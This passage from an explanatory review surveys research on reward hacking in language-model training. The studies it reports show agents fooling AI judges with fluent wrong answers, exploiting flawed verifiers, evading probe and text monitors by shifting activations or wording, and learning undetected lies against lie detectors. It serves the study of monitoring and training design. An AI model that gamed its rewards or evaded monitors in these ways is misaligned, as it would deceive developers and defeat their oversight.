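Here a is the early rate of improvement, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4.

| Distance d | Answers sampled (n) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The small judge's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score has no reason to stop at 148. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found that true quality follows d × (a − b × log d). This curve falls more gradually after its peak, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, rather than twice that distance.

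Agents reached higher true quality when their judges were larger or had been trained on more comparisons. The agent's size mattered less. An agent with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, although the researchers tried only these two sizes. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

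Simple noise in the judge's scores would not produce this curve. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points higher are then 1 point better on average, and noise accounts for the other point. True quality still rises with the score, so the observed fall must come from another kind of error, or from noise that takes extreme values more often than a normal distribution does.

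### How far an agent fools its judge, and how soon

Developers now often use an ordinary language model as a judge by prompting it rather than training it for the task. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two agents, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight such judges on school-level maths problems, in 12 agent-judge pairings. The judge saw the problem and the agent's solution but not the correct answer. It was asked whether the solution was correct, and the agent's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

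Before training, Wang measured each judge's *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. Wang then measured how deeply the agent fooled the judge:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share at the start) ÷ (1 − share at the start)

The table shows the results for the smaller agent, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. The strongest judge accepted 16% of this agent's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training, so the fooled fraction was about 0.37. A fooled fraction of 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer.

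| Judge (billions of parameters) | AUC before training | Fooled fraction late in training | Test answers accepted, before → after 150 steps | Test answers correct after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.762 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
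| OLMo 2 (7) | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 (1) | 0.759 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 2% |

Average accuracy on the test problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. For comparison, Wang also trained both agents with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger agent gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it had missed an improvement when trained against a judge. The smaller agent showed no clear gain even with the true reward, so the judges may not explain why it failed to improve. With the true reward, however, it still solved 32% of the problems after 150 steps, so the judges do explain why it got worse when trained against them.

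The agents fooled the judges with fluent solutions that contained a mistake, not with odd symbols or flattery. The strongest judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

The more accurate a judge was before training, the less the agent fooled it. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, so the true relationship could be anywhere from quite weak to almost perfect. Within each family of models, the agent fooled the larger judge less, but across families, size predicted the fooled fraction poorly. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

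Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance are evidence against another explanation, that the gap in ability between agent and judge determines how soon hacking begins. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller agent than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger agent. If the explanation were right, the fooled fraction should have taken at least as long to reach one half with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but it took about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. In the other comparison, it took 19 steps with the judge that had the larger lead and 37 with the other.

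Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between the gap and the onset of hacking was only 0.15, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 0.72. AUC did not clearly predict onset either, with a correlation of 0.51 and an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Many pairings also share a judge or an agent, so these intervals understate the uncertainty. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it solved about as many problems as the agent did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the agents they score.

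### Weak and strong verifiers

Medical and scientific questions often have no single correct answer to check against, so developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A judge then decides which criteria each answer satisfies. Researchers call a judge that makes such accept-or-reject decisions a *verifier*, a term that also covers ordinary programs that check answers.

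In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent against a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both verifiers with a panel of three more capable models from different companies, whose verdicts were not used in the reward. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both fields.

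With the weak verifier, the agent's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although the scores the weak verifier gave the agent had kept rising. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers also measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Larger agents, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise on medical questions under the weak verifier.

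The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated a claim as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted text that was on topic but missed the specific point. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the errors, and these proportions barely changed during training, even as the agent caused more of these errors.

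A strong verifier can't correct a poor rubric. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the agent trained with the strong verifier to the untrained one in 85.8% of cases. When the same judges assessed overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained agent in 78.4% of cases. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including specific content, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content.

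Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their panel consists of three AI models, so mistakes that all three share would not show up. The panel agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another.

### Why random errors do less harm

A verifier's error rate does not determine how much harm it does. Many of these experiments use a method in which the agent writes several answers to the same question. The training algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a random fault reverses all the scores in a group with probability p. The update then points the right way with probability 1 − p and the opposite way with probability p, so on average it is

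(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

times the correct update. If 20% of groups are reversed, 60% of the learning signal remains, and it still points in the right direction.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested this on short programming problems. At error rates of up to 20%, the trained agent scored within 1 percentage point of an agent trained without errors, and at 30% it scored about 2 points lower. The interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the loss could exceed 1 point. At 40% and above, performance dropped sharply. The researchers drew new errors each time, so the agent had no pattern to learn. In tests with AI verifiers, an agent trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier scored 0.871 and one trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier scored 0.704, compared with 0.900 for an agent trained with exact tests. These were single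 runs, and the two verifiers differed in how many errors they made as well as in which ones.

Systematic errors depend on what the answer contains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an exact verifier for sums with decimals. Agents solved about 20% of the sums before training and about 90% after training with the exact verifier, without the added errors.

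Rejecting correct answers only delayed learning. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, one agent learned to answer in Chinese. Accepting incorrect answers was worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, it soon accepted almost every answer, and the agent stopped improving because they all earned the same reward.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the agent put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below the normal result. When the word was "python", the agent began writing imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy fell further with "python" because the imitation code replaced the calculation, whereas the agent could still do the calculation after writing "Certainly".

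The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct value. The verifier made fewer errors at first, but the agent ended up worse because the reward pushed its answers consistently too high or too low. Using the exact verifier in one step out of ten mostly fixed runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step.

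A verifier's errors also do more harm when it accepts the same wrong answer to many questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. When each problem had its own wrong answer, wrong answers made up 2.5% of accepted answers after training, down from 12.8%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, it made up 16.0%, although the ten runs varied widely.

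The model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on only one of 64 problems, training on the other 63 suppresses it, but nothing suppresses an answer accepted on all 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the model. They also compared correcting a shared error, where the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many problems, with correcting an equal number of scattered errors. Correcting the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate in one setting and 38 points more accurate in another with larger training steps. Whether a shared error grows above its original level also depends on the size of those steps, and nobody has yet tested the effect on a full-sized language model.

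### A judge that did no harm

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. They could calculate the true reward exactly because a program identified which facts had determined the decision. Training on this exact reward raised the agent's score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

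The researchers then used deliberately flawed verifiers. One checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but did not check for irrelevant ones. The agent learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. This verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In ten further runs on other hardware and models, the true score was again lower than with the exact reward, but by much less.

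Some flawed verifiers did little damage because they still ranked explanations almost correctly. A verifier missing one of the access rules misjudged many cases, but agents trained on it scored 0.875 and 0.840, about as well as those trained on the exact reward. The researchers measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The verifier that ignored padding had a selection error of 0.21.

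Random noise did more damage here than in the programming experiment. When each fact had a 15% chance of being misread, the agent ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. But each explanation involved ten facts, so about 80% of explanations had at least one misread fact.

Training with an AI judge, by contrast, did no measurable harm, and the agent scored 0.865, almost the same as with the exact reward. This is probably because the judge ranked accurately, with a selection error of only 0.09. The judge also tended to score the researchers' test explanations too low, which leaves an agent less to exploit than scoring too high does. That is probably the weaker explanation, because the judge scored the agent's own answers too high at the start of training.

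This result is consistent with the failures elsewhere because the judge had a narrow task. It only identified which facts an explanation cited, and a program then checked whether those were the right ones. Wang's judges had to decide whether a solution was correct, and a fluent mistake could mislead them. Even so, the smaller agent in Wang's work got no worse under the most accurate judge. Arunkumar and colleagues tested only one AI judge in one main run, so their result shows that a fixed AI judge can be safe to train against but doesn't establish that most are.

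### Predicting which loophole an agent will find

Accuracy tests may not reveal which judges an agent will exploit, and they can also be misleading about accuracy itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set its developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that training can reinforce a trick only if the agent tries it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates, multiplied by the number of answers in a training step, the trick's *exposure*:

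exposure = answers per step × share of answers using the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

Suppose an agent writes 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A trick that always fools the judge but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns less than one, so the agent is likely to adopt the less reliable trick first.

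The researchers studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct, with seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. The agent almost never produced such answers on its own (19 times in about 175,000), so the researchers added them to its earlier training data in controlled amounts. Agents exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of empty answer the agent adopted first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the kind the judge accepted most often in only 6. In six further runs with far fewer added examples, exposure again predicted which kind the agent would adopt first, and roughly when.

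In these experiments, a judge's accuracy did not reliably predict whether agents would exploit it. One judge was correct on 97.9% of ordinary answers and another on 93.3%, yet agents exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. Agents exploited the judges only on hard problems, where they have few other ways to earn a reward. When a judge accepts a trick on such a problem, that trick is often the only success in its group, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly.

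Exposure predicts only the first trick, and in several runs another trick later replaced it, usually one that the judge accepted more often. The method also requires a list of tricks to check, and the fluent wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judges would not be on it. Wang tried to predict how deeply an agent would fool three new judges, using measurements made before training. Ranking the judges by AUC gave the right order, but a random ranking would do so one time in six.

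Training records cannot show whether the agent is exploiting the judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how a rising reward can hide falling quality. If the verifier accepts 50% of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, 45% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If it later accepts 60% and three-tenths of those are wrong, the reward has risen, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen to 42%.

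The proof compares two possible worlds in which the verifier accepts the same answers. In one world all the accepted answers are correct, and in the other some are wrong. The agent receives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same records, and no monitor that reads only those records can distinguish the two worlds.

This rules out a guarantee, but there may still be useful clues. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely their agent was to give certain answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. The difference shrank as the agent learned what the rubric required, and it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving, a change that the verifier's own scores did not reveal.

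A more dependable remedy is to check some of the answers the verifier accepted by other means and use the results in training. Moya and colleagues give conditions under which such audits reduce wrong answers and increase correct ones. When they trained a language model on the verifier's reward alone, the reward rose but correctness fell. Adding the audits reversed the decline.

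## Penalising an agent when a monitor flags it

In many training runs, a test rewards the agent for doing its task, and a monitor reduces that reward when it detects cheating. The agent can then keep its full reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks in which it could gain reward by cheating. The prompts did not explain the loopholes, and the researchers had not previously trained the model to use them.

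In the coding task, the agent gets 3 points if its program passes the tests and 0.5 if the program compiles. It can collect all 3.5 points by replacing the function that runs the tests. In the medical task, the agent answers patients' questions and gets 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer. It also gets half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, so it can earn points through flattery. In the third task, the agent writes a short biography of a famous person, and the amount of detail counts twice as much as accuracy. Without a monitor, the agent learned to invent details, and the share of its claims that a reference article supported fell from 23% to 11%.

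The researchers tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe. For the coding task, they trained it on examples of deception unrelated to programming. The other was a text monitor, a much larger language model that read each answer and rated it from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. Its instructions described how the tests worked but did not mention the loophole. The agent wrote no chain of thought, so neither monitor could use its reasoning.

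Results can vary a lot between runs, so the researchers repeated each experiment ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time. They counted a coding run as hacking if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones at some point, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its original level.

In the basic design, the agent lost 3 points each time the monitor flagged it in the coding task. Most runs still ended in hacking. Agents trained with the text monitor solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did much worse than agents trained on the same problems without the loophole.

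### Two ways to evade a probe

An agent can get a cheating answer past a probe in two ways. In *semantic evasion*, it writes the kind of cheating answer that the probe misjudged before training. In *representation evasion*, its internal activations shift, so the probe gives the same text a lower score than it would have before training.

To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues ran the probe twice on each answer, once with the trained agent's activations and once with those of the original model:

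representation drift = score from the trained agent's activations − score from the original model's activations

Suppose the probe flags any answer that scores above 0.48, and a cheating answer scores 0.30 with the original model's activations and 0.06 with the trained agent's. The probe would miss this answer even with the original model's activations, which is semantic evasion. The drift of −0.24 between the two scores is representation evasion, and it is about the average in the coding runs with the basic probe penalty.

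In all of these runs, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion appeared only after hacking had become common. A developer who examined only the finished agent would find both and could wrongly conclude that the shift in activations had let the hacking start, when the probe's original errors were enough to allow it.

Representation evasion may still be the more serious problem, because it could also cause errors in other tools that read activations, with no visible sign in the agent's answers. In these runs, though, the shift was mostly local. It was large in the layer the probe read and smaller in a nearby layer, while scores from much earlier and later layers did not fall. Probes on those earlier and later layers might still work, at least until a developer trains against them too.

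The drift measure comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), which also trained agents against probes. A developer can train against a probe by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that the training algorithm receives only a number for each answer. The developer can also build the probe into the training calculation, which lets the algorithm work out which changes in the activations would lower the probe's score. Wong and colleagues present their result as contrary to that earlier work, because an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause representation evasion in their runs. The two studies used different models and coding tasks, so each result may hold only in its own setting. But developers can't assume that an agent's activations will stay the same just because the probe affects only the reward.

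An agent can mislead a text monitor only through what it writes. Wong and colleagues compared cheating programs from runs with and without the text monitor. An explanation followed the code in 29% of cheating programs with the monitor and 5% without it, even though the monitor was instructed not to trust explanations. Comments admitting that the code was broken or unfinished appeared in 6% of cheating programs with the monitor and 42% without it. The monitor caught cheating more often when a program contained such an admission.

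No single feature explains much of the evasion. The monitor's accuracy on cheating programs had a correlation of −0.03 with trailing explanations and 0.17 with admissions. Some changes made cheating easier to catch. For example, cheating programs more often began with an introduction, and the monitor did better on programs that had one.

### When hacking pays

A short calculation shows how good a monitor has to be before honest work earns more than hacking. Wong and colleagues estimate that honest attempts at the coding task succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began to spread. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. With a penalty of 3 points,

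hacking earns 3 + 0.5 − 3t

honest work earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 3f

If the monitor is 90% accurate and makes both kinds of error equally often, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1. Hacking then earns 0.8 on average, and honest work earns 1.25.

| Monitor's accuracy | Hacking earns | Honest work earns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 82.5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

The break-even accuracy is 82.5%. At 70% accuracy, hacking earns more than twice as much as honest work, so an agent that finds the loophole should keep using it.

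In Wong and colleagues' runs with simulated monitors of this kind, higher accuracy led to less hacking and better programs, as expected. Even the 70%-accurate monitor did no worse than the real ones, but that is a low standard because the agent hacked in most runs with the real monitors.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading when one kind of error is more common than the other. Rearranging the two formulas shows that honest work earns more reward than hacking only if t − f is greater than 0.65. Before training, the main text monitor was about 86% accurate, above the break-even figure. But it caught only 67% of cheating programs and flagged 3.5% of the others, a difference of about 0.64, so by this measure hacking already earned very slightly more reward than honest work.

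These rates describe only the start of training. Before training, GLM 5.1, a more capable model, had almost the same rates as the main text monitor. Yet agents trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the main monitor. GLM 5.1 lost less of its accuracy during training, as more capable monitors generally did in a comparison of only four. Letting the monitors reason before they answered helped the main one but made GLM 5.1 worse.

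The agent's incentive to cheat also depends on its ability. With the 90% monitor, honest work earns more reward only if the agent solves more than 20% of the problems, so harder problems make cheating more attractive. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems and no monitor, the agent hacked in 60% of runs, compared with all runs on the hard problems, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Training for twice as long made little difference.

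The calculation cannot explain that improvement, because hacking without a monitor always earns the full 3.5 points. As with fixed judges, training probably reinforces cheating less on problems the agent often solves honestly.

### Heavier penalties and dropped answers

If a penalty is too light, an agent can accept it and hack anyway. When Wong and colleagues halved the penalty or made the monitor flag fewer answers, agents hacked openly without learning to evade the monitor.

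The researchers measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps of training. They could raise this ratio with a heavier penalty, a lower threshold for flagging, or a penalty that rose with the monitor's score. A higher ratio was associated with less hacking (correlation of −0.65). With probes, it was also associated, more weakly, with more representation evasion (correlation of 0.24 with the size of the drift).

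The heaviest penalties sometimes stopped the agent from doing the task. With a double-weight penalty that rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the agent giving only wrong answers, such as a program that returned its input unchanged. When the monitor penalises nearly every answer to a problem, an empty answer that it doesn't flag scores above the group's average, and training makes such answers more common. These agents also showed the largest shifts in activations, averaging −0.62, so their empty answers were partly a way to evade the probe.

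Instead of penalising flagged answers, developers can drop them from training, which researchers call *screening*. With probes, screening eliminated representation evasion, probably because the algorithm no longer compared penalised answers with unpenalised ones. Agents still learned to hack by semantic evasion, and screening did not help with text monitors.

Screening can fail even with a perfect monitor. In one experiment, the researchers used the true labels to drop every answer that replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem, but the agent still learned to hack in four of the ten runs. Some of the remaining answers replaced the tests but also contained a correct program, and rewarding them taught the agent to replace the tests habitually. Screening removes only some examples of this habit, whereas a penalty discourages it.

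A monitor can also lose accuracy when the agent has no cheating to hide. In one coding run, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold so low that it initially flagged about 60% of answers. The agent never cheated, so every flag was a false alarm. Over 400 steps, the agent's activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, which looked like an improvement on these honest answers. But on a set of cheating programs, the share the probe caught had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of the cases if the agent had started to cheat later.

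The researchers also trained a new probe on cheating programs from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with this probe as the monitor, the agent did not hack in any of them and its activations did not shift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs that presented the problems in a new order, but in those runs the activations drifted by an average of −0.32, at least as much as with the original probe. A developer who looked only at the agent's behaviour would miss this loss of monitoring.

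### When a lie detector leads to honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe at an earlier stage, when people label examples of good and bad answers. They wanted to know when this produces an honest agent and when it produces one that lies undetected.

They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicted the background. In one, a company's finance chief asks its AI system whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The system's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this, and the lie denies that anything unusual happened.

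In Cundy and Gleave's scenario, cheap labellers prefer the agent's lies because they do not recognise them. A lie detector flags suspicious answers, and more careful labellers check those. The simulated labellers give fixed scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. A truthful agent therefore earns less than one that always gets away with lying.

Suppose the detector's misses were random and it caught a share t of lies. A lie would then score

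2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average, which exceeds 1 only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. In the experiments, agents became deceptive at much higher detection rates. This is what one would expect if the agents learned which lies the detector tends to miss. The detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the agent in training, so the agents could evade it only by changing their words.

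One of the three conditions that largely decided the outcome was the detector's true positive rate. When agents learned by trying out their own answers, as Wong and colleagues' agents did, those trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of their answers, compared with 93% for those trained with a detector that caught 57%. Lying fell abruptly at a true positive rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

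The amount of exploration mattered too. Cundy and Gleave trained some agents on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without letting them try their own. These agents lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. They had less chance to discover which lies the detector would miss, although they still picked up some of the labellers' preference for lies.

The last condition was the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which had learned to be fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. A similar penalty had worked much like stopping training early when the judges were fixed, but here its strength could determine whether the agent was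 honest.

Taufeeque and colleagues found related results for probes in a coding task. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), hacking and evasion were common when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, and honest behaviour appeared when both this penalty and the probe's penalty were high enough. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that heavier monitor penalties reduce hacking, but it conflicts with any hope that they do so without side effects.

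These conditions may also explain part of the difference between the studies. Cundy and Gleave normally set the weight of the penalty for moving away to 0.1, and lying became common with the weaker detector when they lowered it below 0.05. Wong and colleagues used 0.001. The rewards differ between the experiments, so the weights are not strictly comparable, but Wong and colleagues' agents had much more freedom to change. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of the largest models also tend to use low weights, because a high one limits what the agent can learn.

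The results are also limited because the labellers followed a formula and the examples did not measure how useful an answer was apart from its honesty. In a real product, a strong penalty for moving away might keep the agent honest but also stop it from improving.

Many of the deceptive agents' lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A developer who lowered the threshold after training could catch many of these lies, but would also get more false alarms.

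### Other monitors and better designs

Training an agent against one monitor can also make its cheating harder for other monitors to detect, so a developer may not be able to rely on a second monitor to catch evasion. Wong and colleagues tested this by showing cheating programs from three runs to three monitors that had played no part in the training. The accuracy of the monitor used in training had fallen by 43 points, and that of the other three fell by 30, 33 and 34 points.

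Most of the evasion therefore carried over, which suggests that different language models share some weaknesses as monitors. The 95% intervals are wide, from 12 to 51 points across the three, and all the monitors had the same instructions, which may have contributed to their shared errors. A second monitor may still help, but a developer should not treat its approval as independent evidence.

Wong and colleagues then tried to improve their designs for the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the thresholds so that the monitors caught more cheating, added easier problems, and replaced the text monitor with a more capable one. When the monitor was a probe, they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. The table shows the change in the share of cheating answers relative to training without a monitor.

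| Task | Monitor | Basic design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical questions | Text monitor | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Text monitor | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of agents trained without the loophole. The text monitor did so without lowering the quality of the answers, while the probe lowered it by 1.2 points. However, at its new threshold, the probe caught 75% of cheating answers in a test but also flagged 48% of non-cheating answers. This is tolerable when the developer only drops the flagged answers, but it wastes much of the agent's work.

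The biography probe was the clearest failure. It caught 68% of invented biographies in advance but only about 30% of those the agent produced as hacking spread. Easier problems and screening made the probe's results slightly worse, so these changes do not help in every case. The improved text monitor stopped the agent from filling biographies with inventions, but only 32% of the agent's claims were correct, compared with 49% for agents trained without the loophole.

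The researchers also used labelled examples from the same tasks to choose the new thresholds. A developer who does not yet know what the cheating will look like would not have such examples. All the agents started from one small model, and a more capable one might find subtler ways to evade a monitor.

### Low scores that reveal nothing

A fall in a monitor's scores during training does not necessarily mean that the cheating has stopped. In October 2026, Zhou and Tao described a case in which the scores were low for an unrelated reason. Their agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing one visible test. It could cheat by writing a program that only returned the answer to that test. The researchers used hidden tests to measure how often it did so.

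In an initial check on saved programs, a probe separated cheating programs from honest ones moderately well, with an AUC of 0.775. During training, however, its score stayed at about one billionth from the first recorded step to the last. In all three runs, the agent ended up cheating on 95% to 97% of problems, almost as often as an agent trained without a monitor (98%).

The probe's score was already at its minimum when training began, so the agent had not learned to evade it. The probe failed because it read the activations in a different place than it had in the first check, when it read them at the end of the program. During training, the software added a question about whether the agent had been truthful, followed by the answer "Yes", and the probe read the activations after that, where its score was always close to zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well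 a working probe would have done, but it shows that a monitor can pass a test beforehand and then have no effect during training.

Zhou and Tao also tried monitors that measured how early in its reasoning the agent settled on its final program. An agent that plans to copy the visible answer can settle on it at once. These monitors worked during training, but their scores were still ambiguous. The median score ended at zero in each of six runs, but the agent cheated on 9% to 16% of problems in three runs and on 88% to 94% in the other three. The agents that cheated more had learned to begin with general remarks about planning, which delayed the answer without changing it.

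The penalty made low scores easy to reach because it applied only to answers that settled earlier than the average for the same problem. A group of answers that all settled late received no penalty. With the monitor that checked a single early point, the mean score was even lower in the run with heavy cheating (0.02) than in the two with less (0.13 and 0.15), and only the hidden tests could distinguish the outcomes.

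Scores can also be low because the agent has changed how it cheats. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target using each of several numbers once. The agent returned its solution and the code that tested it. They deliberately used a monitor that detected only one form of cheating, in which the agent replaced the test with one that always passes.

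Penalising flagged answers eliminated this form of cheating. But in about 26% of answers, the agent instead removed the part of the test that checked whether it had used each number only once. The monitor flagged none of these answers. The results were similar for every penalty size the researchers tried.

### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that uses a monitor without changing the reward. It adds two small sets of new parameters to the agent and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the monitor flags an answer, the training algorithm updates only one of these sets; otherwise, it updates both. After training, the developer deletes the set that learned from the flagged answers, hoping this also removes the cheating.

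The agent gains nothing from evading the monitor, because flagging an answer doesn't reduce its reward. In the arithmetic task, the agent used the detectable form of cheating in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers deleted the extra parameters, all forms of cheating fell almost to zero. On a version of the task with no loophole, the agent's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the algorithm instead ignored the monitor and updated both sets of parameters on every answer, deleting one set left cheating at about 22%, so the monitor's information helped reduce cheating.

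The undetectable forms of cheating never became common during this training, probably because the detectable form still earned the full reward and so there was little pressure on the agent to find others. The method may therefore fail if the monitor misses the form of cheating that the agent finds first. The algorithm would then update both sets of parameters on it, and deleting one set might not remove the cheating.

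The method also requires some training in which only the parameters that the developer plans to keep are active. For the arithmetic task, the researchers used a different set of programming problems, which had no loophole. In six smaller experiments, they used the original tasks for this part and penalised flagged answers, so the monitor affected some of the reward. The agents still did not learn the undetected forms of cheating that they learned under ordinary penalties. In one of these experiments, the agent earned a bonus for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor detected every such word except "indeed". An ordinary penalty taught the agent to use "indeed" consistently.

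## Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

The agents in Wong and colleagues' experiments wrote no reasoning, so a monitor could use only the finished answer or the activations behind it. Most of the strongest models now write a chain of thought first, which a monitor can also read. It often contains plans that the finished work does not reveal, but it stays informative only as long as nothing trains the model to make its reasoning look good.

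### Why written reasoning helps

A coding agent might delete a test legitimately, because the test is faulty, or to get rid of a test that its program fails. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can distinguish them if the agent has written that it can't make the program pass and that removing the test is quicker.

Models write such things down because doing so helps them with the task. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, and it uses the text it has already written as working memory. On a hard task it needs to write out intermediate steps, and these will often include any plan to cheat that takes several steps. On an easy task it may not need to write anything, so reading the reasoning is most useful for detecting misbehaviour that takes some thought.

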